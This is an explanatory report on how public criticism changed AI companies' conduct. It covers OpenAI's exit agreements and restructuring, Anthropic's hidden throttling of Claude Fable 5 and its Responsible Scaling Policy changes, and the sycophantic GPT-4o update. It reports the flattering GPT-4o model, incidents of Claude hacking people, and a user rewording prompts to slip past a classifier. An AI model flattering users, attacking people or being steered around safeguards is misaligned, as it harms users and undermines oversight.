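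Outsiders could not easily check that OpenAI had released everyone from their non-disparagement agreements, because people still bound by one could not mention it. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, members of the forum LessWrong noted that few people had confirmed their release. They invited former employees to say publicly that they were free to speak, so that silence would suggest someone was still bound.

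The reporting very probably caused most of this change. Altman said that OpenAI had already begun revising its standard exit papers, which would explain the new terms for future leavers but not why the company released people who had left years before, six days after the story appeared. OpenAI also gave up little, since it said it had never used the clause. And it had good reason to hurry, because current employees had just learned that their own shares could be at risk if they left. Some were already raising concerns internally, Bloomberg reported, in a week when two leaders of OpenAI's safety research had resigned.

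At the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to sign secret agreements not to criticise it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements. He said it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

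McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that those he had seen clearly required secrecy. In a follow-up, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish said that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements. Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, then confirmed that he had signed one for a cash payment. He had asked Anthropic to release him from it once the discussion began, and Anthropic had agreed.

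If McCandlish's date is right, Anthropic started changing its standard contracts four weeks before Habryka's comment, so the comment did not cause that change. The timing suggests that the OpenAI story did, since it broke two weeks before 1 June and would have made any AI company review its own contracts. The comment did lead to Nanda's release and probably to the permission to speak. These changes were partial, because Anthropic still intended to honour other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

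### "A Right to Warn"

Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees turned the dispute into general demands on 4 June 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, because they know things outsiders don't. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

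Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of them signed anonymously. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee to give his name. He was still bound by his secret agreement with Anthropic, the kind of contract that the first demand would have ended.

In its immediate reply, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." The Decoder reported that the company already had an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. Altman sat on that committee, so reports to it were not independent of management. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included instructions for using the hotline and a commitment not to punish staff for reports made in good faith.

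When AIWI and its allies began campaigning in mid-2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, only OpenAI had published its policy in full. Anthropic appears to have followed around the end of that year. By then California had passed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks and, from January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing severe risks. The table compares the letter's demands with OpenAI's practice and the new law.

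| What the letter asked for | OpenAI | California law from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts that ban criticism about risks, and no threats to equity | Dropped most such terms in May 2024, before the letter | Bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting severe risks to the authorities |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous hotline, but no independent expert body | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on reports |
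| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, while protecting trade secrets | Policy covers reports inside the company and to government | Protects reports to managers and authorities, but not to the public |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information if other channels fail | No known promise | No protection |

The pattern is consistent with companies granting requests that burden them little and refusing those that burden them more. A hotline is easy to set up, and the company controls what happens to the reports. The fourth demand would have let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then make the company's secrets public, and no frontier developer is known to have accepted it. It is harder to say how much the letter contributed to the changes companies did make. OpenAI settled the first demand before the letter came out. When it published its policy,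 several other groups were also pressing for whistleblower protection, including former employees who had complained to the US securities regulator in July 2024 about OpenAI's contracts. For the companies that waited until 2026, the law is a more likely cause than the letter.

### OpenAI's restructuring

The letter that preceded the largest change was not addressed to a company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and since 2019 has run its business through a for-profit subsidiary under the charity's control. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The charity would have kept shares but lost control. OpenAI had a strong reason to go ahead, because part of a $40 billion funding round depended on its restructuring by the end of 2025.

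In April 2025, more than thirty people published an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They included former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton, and the Nobel-winning economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. They asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to go to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan and to make sure its charity stayed in charge. State attorneys general can do this because they oversee charities.

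On 5 May, less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. OpenAI thus acknowledged that outside input contributed to the change, but Taylor didn't name the letter in his statement.

The attorneys general probably influenced the decision more than the letter did. Both had been examining the plan since December, when California's Rob Bonta asked OpenAI for information and Delaware's Kathy Jennings told a federal court that she was reviewing it. A company of OpenAI's size is unlikely to redesign its ownership in under two weeks, so the talks had probably reached this point before the letter appeared. Others were pressing for the same thing, including Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company over the change,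 and California foundations and charities that had petitioned Bonta.

The letter may still have helped, because it set out the legal case in public and showed the attorneys general that they would have respected allies if they fought OpenAI. But it would probably have achieved little if the officials had lacked the power to block the plan. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google that August could at most threaten future legislation.

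Critics continued to press OpenAI over the following months. The letter's organisers argued that the new plan still weakened the charity. In June, two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", which used legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question the company's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025). In September, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to its chatbot and said the company's safeguards had not worked.

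They let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, with conditions that included the following:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to hold back a model.
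- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he may observe.

The signatories got a partial change. The charity kept formal control, and its safety committee gained a power that outsiders can hold it to account for using. But the charity owned only about a quarter of the company, and at first everyone on its board except Kolter was also a director of the company. People who sit on both boards may find it hard to overrule decisions they made as company directors.

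### OpenAI's subpoenas

Starting in August 2025, the lawyers defending OpenAI against Musk's lawsuit also subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had questioned the company's restructuring or conduct, by NBC News's count. They included the Future of Life Institute; The Midas Project, one of the watchdogs behind "The OpenAI Files"; and Encode, a small group that had lobbied for SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, disclosed in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

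Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon thought the filing raised fair questions. Musk had also tried to buy OpenAI's assets earlier that year and had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so it was reasonable for the company to ask about his role.

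But that explanation covers only some of what OpenAI demanded. Messages about a California safety bill have little to do with whether Musk paid for a legal brief, and The Midas Project has campaigned against Musk's own AI company. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. The subpoenas are best classed as retaliation, at least in effect. OpenAI may not have meant to punish anyone, but a demand for years of correspondence takes up a small group's time, adds to its legal fees, and shows its sources that their messages may not stay private.

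### The 2026 letter from AI insiders

By July 2026, large numbers of people inside the companies were signing letters about the pace of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies and had 1,171 a day later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

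The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Some coverage, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made this request sound more drastic than it was. As Stan points out, the signatories asked only to make sure that slowing down would be possible later, not for anyone to slow down yet.

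Its reasoning is close to that of the 2023 pause letter. Both say that competition keeps any company from stopping alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But the earlier letter asked the companies to act, while this one asked the US government, so the companies could endorse it without changing anything they were doing. It also doesn't count as outside criticism, since the signatories included the people who run the companies. The letter is better evidence that the critics' diagnosis had won support inside the industry than that the companies had done what the critics asked. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it and wrote that he would also like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

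Companies went further in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI threatened humanity. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that Amodei published a plan for international agreements, ordered from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would put a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither the 2023 letter nor the insiders' letter had asked for this access, and granting it did not itself slow development.

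Obstacles to slowing down remained: President Trump opposed it, Chinese companies were competing with American ones, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait until at least the following year while it worked on safety. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) also described forces still pushing for acceleration. Vice-President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. At the end of September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies promised to police themselves (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*).

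## User complaints about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o

Complaints from users have produced faster changes than most open letters. In June 2026, a day after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to tell users whenever a previously hidden restriction affected their requests. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after the rollout began. Anthropic's reversal is the better test of whether criticism can change a company's mind, because Anthropic had deliberately hidden the restriction, while OpenAI was fixing a fault it had never wanted.

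### The hidden restriction in Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small number of vetted partners because of its abilities in hacking and biology. To release Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, Anthropic added classifiers, AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic did the same for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.

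On page 13 of a 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with developing frontier language models, but less well and without telling the user. The company has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the original at length. The original covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, and listed three ways Anthropic could weaken the answers: altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

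Anthropic gave safety as its reason. In its *System Card* (2026), it worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is unsure how severe that risk is. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also hinder people who ignore the terms. The barrier would slow down Anthropic's competitors, so it is hard to separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

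Anthropic waited until after the backlash to explain why it had hidden the safeguard. According to its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible safeguard therefore has to be broader, so it takes longer to build and blocks more harmless requests. A hidden one could be narrower, which would let Anthropic release the model sooner. The problem is real. Mowshowitz quotes a user who reported, perhaps jokingly, that Fable would help with research as long as the user avoided the word "improve" and added "for safety reasons" every six words.

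### The objections

Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, but asked why it had not built a visible filter for AI research too.

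According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics also feared that the secrecy meant academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly. A researcher who got a poor answer to a question about training models could not tell whether Fable 5 lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it.

The critics included former Anthropic employees and AI safety experts who typically side with the company (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). One former employee, Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested that the restriction would hinder the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

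Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had good reasons to keep rivals from using Fable to build frontier models, but called the hidden method a "no good, very bad move". The 0.03% estimate covered only the requests whose answers Anthropic would weaken. Far more users would worry, because anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage. Mowshowitz would have preferred a visible restriction, even if it triggered ten times as often.

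Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed instead that the company with the top model stop using it to advance the frontier and give everyone else access.

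In partial defence, Mowshowitz argued that every AI company already suppresses some answers in ways users can't see, such as by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. But a user can usually notice when a model avoids a subject. Fable 5's weakened answers would have looked like its best, so the user might have relied on a bad one.

### What Anthropic changed and what it kept

Anthropic gave in to the complaints late on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company revised the system card on 11 June.

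| | At release | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted work | Developing frontier language models | The same |
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers, with its abilities secretly reduced | In Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers; developers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a substitute model |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the reason for the refusal |
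| Harmless requests flagged by mistake | Very few, according to Anthropic | More, at least at first |

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its terms of service and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, national security. For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own AI chips. The restriction also outlasted the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market later that month. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists it for the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2 as well, and Opus 5 now answers the flagged requests.

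Anthropic had warned that visible safeguards would flag more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, still cautions that harmless machine learning work can trigger the restriction. But by September 2026 the company counted this category among those with the fewest mistakes. That assessment rests on Anthropic's own measurement, and outsiders see only the refusals they receive. Anthropic charges for refusals in the categories with the fewest mistakes, even when the model has produced no output, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A developer can therefore pay for the refusal of a harmless request.

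Users can at least complain about mistakes they can see. Under the hidden system, they could not have reported a wrongly flagged request because they would not have known about it. Understanding AI found that the biology safeguard reacted to the question "What is protein?" on 10 June, but Fable 5 answered it normally the next day. Two months later, Anthropic announced an update that, in its own testing, cut biology-related switches to weaker models by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

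Anthropic made a partial change. Lambert got the visible classifier he had asked about and praised the company for acting quickly, but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but said dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. Anthropic did not adopt Howard's proposal.

The criticism almost certainly caused the change. Anthropic had defended the restriction in its system card on 9 June, and it is hard to think of another reason for it to apologise a day later. The change was also easy to make, because Anthropic already had a system for switching users to Opus 4.8 and only had to extend it to another subject. A long argument would have hurt the company, which was launching its flagship product and had just filed confidentially to go public. Earlier in the year, developers had complained about unannounced changes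 that they said made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse.

The critics knew about the restriction, and could object to it, only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. Outsiders would have struggled to detect a slight loss of quality in 0.03% of traffic, especially when the answers still looked helpful. The disclosure was deep inside the card, and the passage that Lambert quotes from the launch announcement covers only the safeguards that notify users. Anthropic would probably have avoided the row by leaving out one paragraph, which could unfortunately lead other companies to disclose less.

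The revised card still includes some of the hidden safeguard's development history. Early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress", but the launched version did not increase signs of distress. Anthropic also interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards during development. The model raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by the time of launch.

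### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

OpenAI had also received warnings, in this case from its own expert testers, before it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored users' feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as they expected. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

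In its first explanation, published on 29 April, OpenAI partly acknowledged the critics' role, thanking "everyone who's spoken up about this" but also citing its own monitoring. It had little reason to resist the criticism, since its published guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy and it could return to the older version.

User feedback had also helped cause the problem. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and OpenAI believes the new score and other changes weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial before the launch had liked the update, but the problem became plain within days of its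 release.

### The testers' warnings

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, admitted that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", and another commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it "paper thin".

OpenAI published a much fuller account on 2 May. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It weighed the testers' impressions against good results from its automated tests and user trial, and launched the update. The company wrote that this was "the wrong call".

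Willison was delighted with OpenAI's second account. Criticism of the first may have prompted it, but OpenAI may have just needed three more days to investigate. Either way, OpenAI disclosed much more than it needed to end the complaints, because users already had the old model back and no outsider could have known about the testers' doubts.

The company also promised to change how it approves updates:

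- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch. This applies even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the trials with users look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before a launch.
- In some cases, volunteers will try a new version before its general release.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

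The first of these rules matters most because it could have stopped the April update. Until then, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and false statements, but used the results more to track overall progress than to decide whether to launch.

Later system cards offer some evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, reports that the model did better than GPT-4o on sycophancy tests. This shows that OpenAI was measuring the problem, but not that a bad score or a tester's unease would have delayed the release. System cards are also a poor way to check the new rules, because OpenAI publishes the cards for big launches and had considered the April update too minor to announce. For such updates, outsiders have to rely on the release notes that OpenAI promised to improve.

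## Criticism of Anthropic's weakened promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. It loosened the promise in stages, and in February 2026 it dropped the part that applied regardless of what its competitors did. Critics objected each time, and Anthropic did not restore what it had removed. But in November 2026 it delayed training its next generation of models and paused the general release of new frontier models, which partly met the critics' wishes.

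### The 2023 policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first safety framework any developer published. Under the policy, if a model had capability X, Anthropic had to have safeguard Y in place or stop. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 would apply to a model that could substantially help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 required filters against such misuse and security strong enough to stop most thieves from copying the model's weights.

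An if-then rule doesn't require anyone to predict when models will become dangerous. It also rewards a company for preparing early, because the company has to stop only if its safeguards fall behind its models. But by 2025 Anthropic's policy had an escape clause that applied if the company thought the case for going ahead outweighed the risk.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. The original had called for tests at least every three months during training and fine-tuning. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, pointed out that full assessments could now be six months apart. It welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its plans for ASL-3 safeguards, although the plans were not binding.

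### The disputes of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Critics compared what Anthropic did with what it had promised.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what danger to look for at the next level. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked. After the article came out, Anthropic added that the policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning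 sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that these were still missing.

The critics were right that Anthropic had dropped a specific promise before it was due. The charge that it did so "quietly" was only half fair because, as the article's correction states, Anthropic had explained the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions. The page itself, however, did not highlight the change.

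Critics also objected to the timing of a change to the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic narrowed on 14 May, eight days before the release. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights from employees who had any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor and argued that stolen weights were not a major part of the risk from amateur weapon-makers. Critics replied that outsiders could not tell how many employees this covered, and that a criminal group could hack one of those employees and use their access. They also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one.

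That suspicion remains unproven. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. A company may also understand a risk better by the time a rule takes effect, and so have good reason to revise the rule. But outsiders can't tell a late revision made for good reasons from one made for convenience, and they have no time to object to either. One suggestion in the debate was that companies allow a short public comment period before changing a framework.

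Anthropic disputed both complaints and changed nothing in response. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists no new version until the following February.

### Version 3.0

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 went much further. It separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic itself plans to do, and the strictest safeguards appear mostly among the recommendations to the industry. Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own if it can't put those safeguards in place. Instead, it publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and issues regular Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

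Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued in the policy that the total risk depends on every developer, so if the careful ones stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself unilaterally while competitors raced ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic, gave a different reason. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause that might be too damaging for the company. This put pressure on staff to conclude that the model fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky expected this pressure to grow as models improved, and thought that people could describe risks more honestly if doing so did not automatically trigger a pause. He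 also conceded that no voluntary policy, old or new, could keep the risks low.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised the change more harshly, saying that Anthropic would now release a potentially unsafe model as long as someone else had done so first. For critics like Mowshowitz, the main issue was trust. People had joined Anthropic, defended it and copied its framework partly because of the promise to pause, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as it was becoming harder to keep. Defenders correctly replied that amending a policy through its own procedures is different from breaking it, but a promise offers little protection if the company can amend it whenever it would otherwise have to pause.

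Karnofsky's argument is the stronger of Anthropic's two, partly because it is awkward for the company to make. It implies that the old policy gave Anthropic's own evaluators a reason to understate danger. The new policy weakens that motive but doesn't remove it, since an alarming Risk Report can still put off customers and attract regulators. The new policy also gives readers less to rely on, because an honest report of high risk no longer obliges Anthropic to do anything in particular.

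The collective action argument is strongest against a long pause with no conditions. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) described an alternative in which one company stops frontier training, defines the pause in its own terms, moves the affected staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would lose weeks or months but would not leave the field permanently to less careful rivals. Version 3.0 does not commit Anthropic to trying such a pause.

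In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, narrowly sided with Anthropic. They thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. But they worried that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

In April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's main competitor had therefore already made its safeguards depend partly on what others did, which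 supports Anthropic's claim that it could not count on rivals to stop with it. But with such clauses, each company can also cite the other's weaker rules as a reason to relax its own.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Critics also objected that Anthropic had written a second, thinner document for California's SB 53. Anthropic could have submitted the RSP as the framework that the law requires, but it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic was the first company to separate the two and that the new framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models.

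The choice of document matters because the law attaches penalties to a company's published framework. If Anthropic keeps its more ambitious promises in the RSP, it can presumably break or amend them without breaking the law. Anthropic can reasonably argue that legal liability for every voluntary promise would discourage it from making any. But the gap on internal use is serious. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was stronger than anything it sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. A model like that can speed up the development of its successors, or cause harm if it escapes control, without being released.

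### The letter to Congress and the leaked bill

Two of Anthropic's dealings with Congress caused it further trouble in 2026. Anthropic wrote to legislators about incidents in which Claude was, as Calvin put it, "hacking random people". It said that a misconfiguration had caused the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later retracted this account. A misconfiguration might explain how a model got access to real targets, but not why it attacked them. It is unclear what prompted the retraction.

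The reaction to a draft bill is better documented. On 16 October Politico published a confidential text that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.
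- The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal court.
- Independent evaluators would check models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The company under review could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- The bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

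Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

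By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and had promised to rewrite it, but had not yet done so. The promise did not cover the complaints about evaluators or blocking powers.

Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on legislation that came closer to the critics on all three points. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quote passages in which he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that the government should license any outside testers and be able to use an administrative process to block both releases and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk.

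The criticism very probably caused much of this shift. The complaints were precise, and the new positions closely address them and came soon after. However, an essay is easier to change than a bill, so what Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for in private will be a better test of the shift.

### Calvin's nine complaints

On 19 October, Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response to the leak was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and he listed nine things the company had done that seemed at odds with its reputation for caution. Amodei answered on X two days later. Mowshowitz (2026) set out the list and summarised the answers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

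| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic has its own team designing custom chips | Rejected: ordinary business, begun before the call to pace the frontier |
| 2. It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Rejected, for the same reason |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | Rejected, for the same reason |
| 4. It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Rejected, for the same reason |
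| 5. Version 3.0 of the RSP abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow or stop | Defended: Anthropic needs the flexibility |
| 6. The Frontier Compliance Framework does not bind internal deployment | Defended, for the same reason |
| 7. The letter to Congress blamed a misconfiguration | Conceded: Anthropic could have handled it better |
| 8. Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the September accord with the White House | Conceded, in the same terms |
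| 9. The draft bill would override state laws and make dangerous models hard to block | Conceded, in the same terms |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three but suggested that a company making so many decisions should expect some mistakes. All three concern statements to officials and the public, and Anthropic has since changed what it said in each case. It retracted the letter, and the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), revised its position on legislation. In a footnote, Amodei also softened the remark about second place, writing that Anthropic's strategy works "to some extent" for a company that is not in the lead. The complaints about Anthropic's safety policies and investments produced no such change.

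Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes that building AI responsibly at the frontier will push other companies to adopt its practices, especially as they compete for staff. Amodei argued that Calvin's list was mostly a consequence of this strategy, and countered with nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included supporting SB 53, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and maintaining biological safeguards so strict that, according to Amodei, rivals use them as a selling point against Claude.

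The item most relevant to pausing was Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models. Constantin (2026) recounts in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that Anthropic had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a few partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions on the list were costly, but suspected that other considerations had forced several of them.

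If Amodei's account of Mythos is right, Anthropic will sometimes hold back a finished model even when no binding rule requires it. That is a fair answer to the charge that dropping the promise meant abandoning caution, but not to Calvin's fifth complaint, because outsiders could not have known in February whether Anthropic would wait.

### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November Amodei announced several measures in the same essay that revised the company's position on legislation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the main ones:

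| Measure | Stated purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January | Protect the weights better and improve alignment | Other research continues |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Improve the classifiers that detect misuse | Anthropic can still use the models itself |
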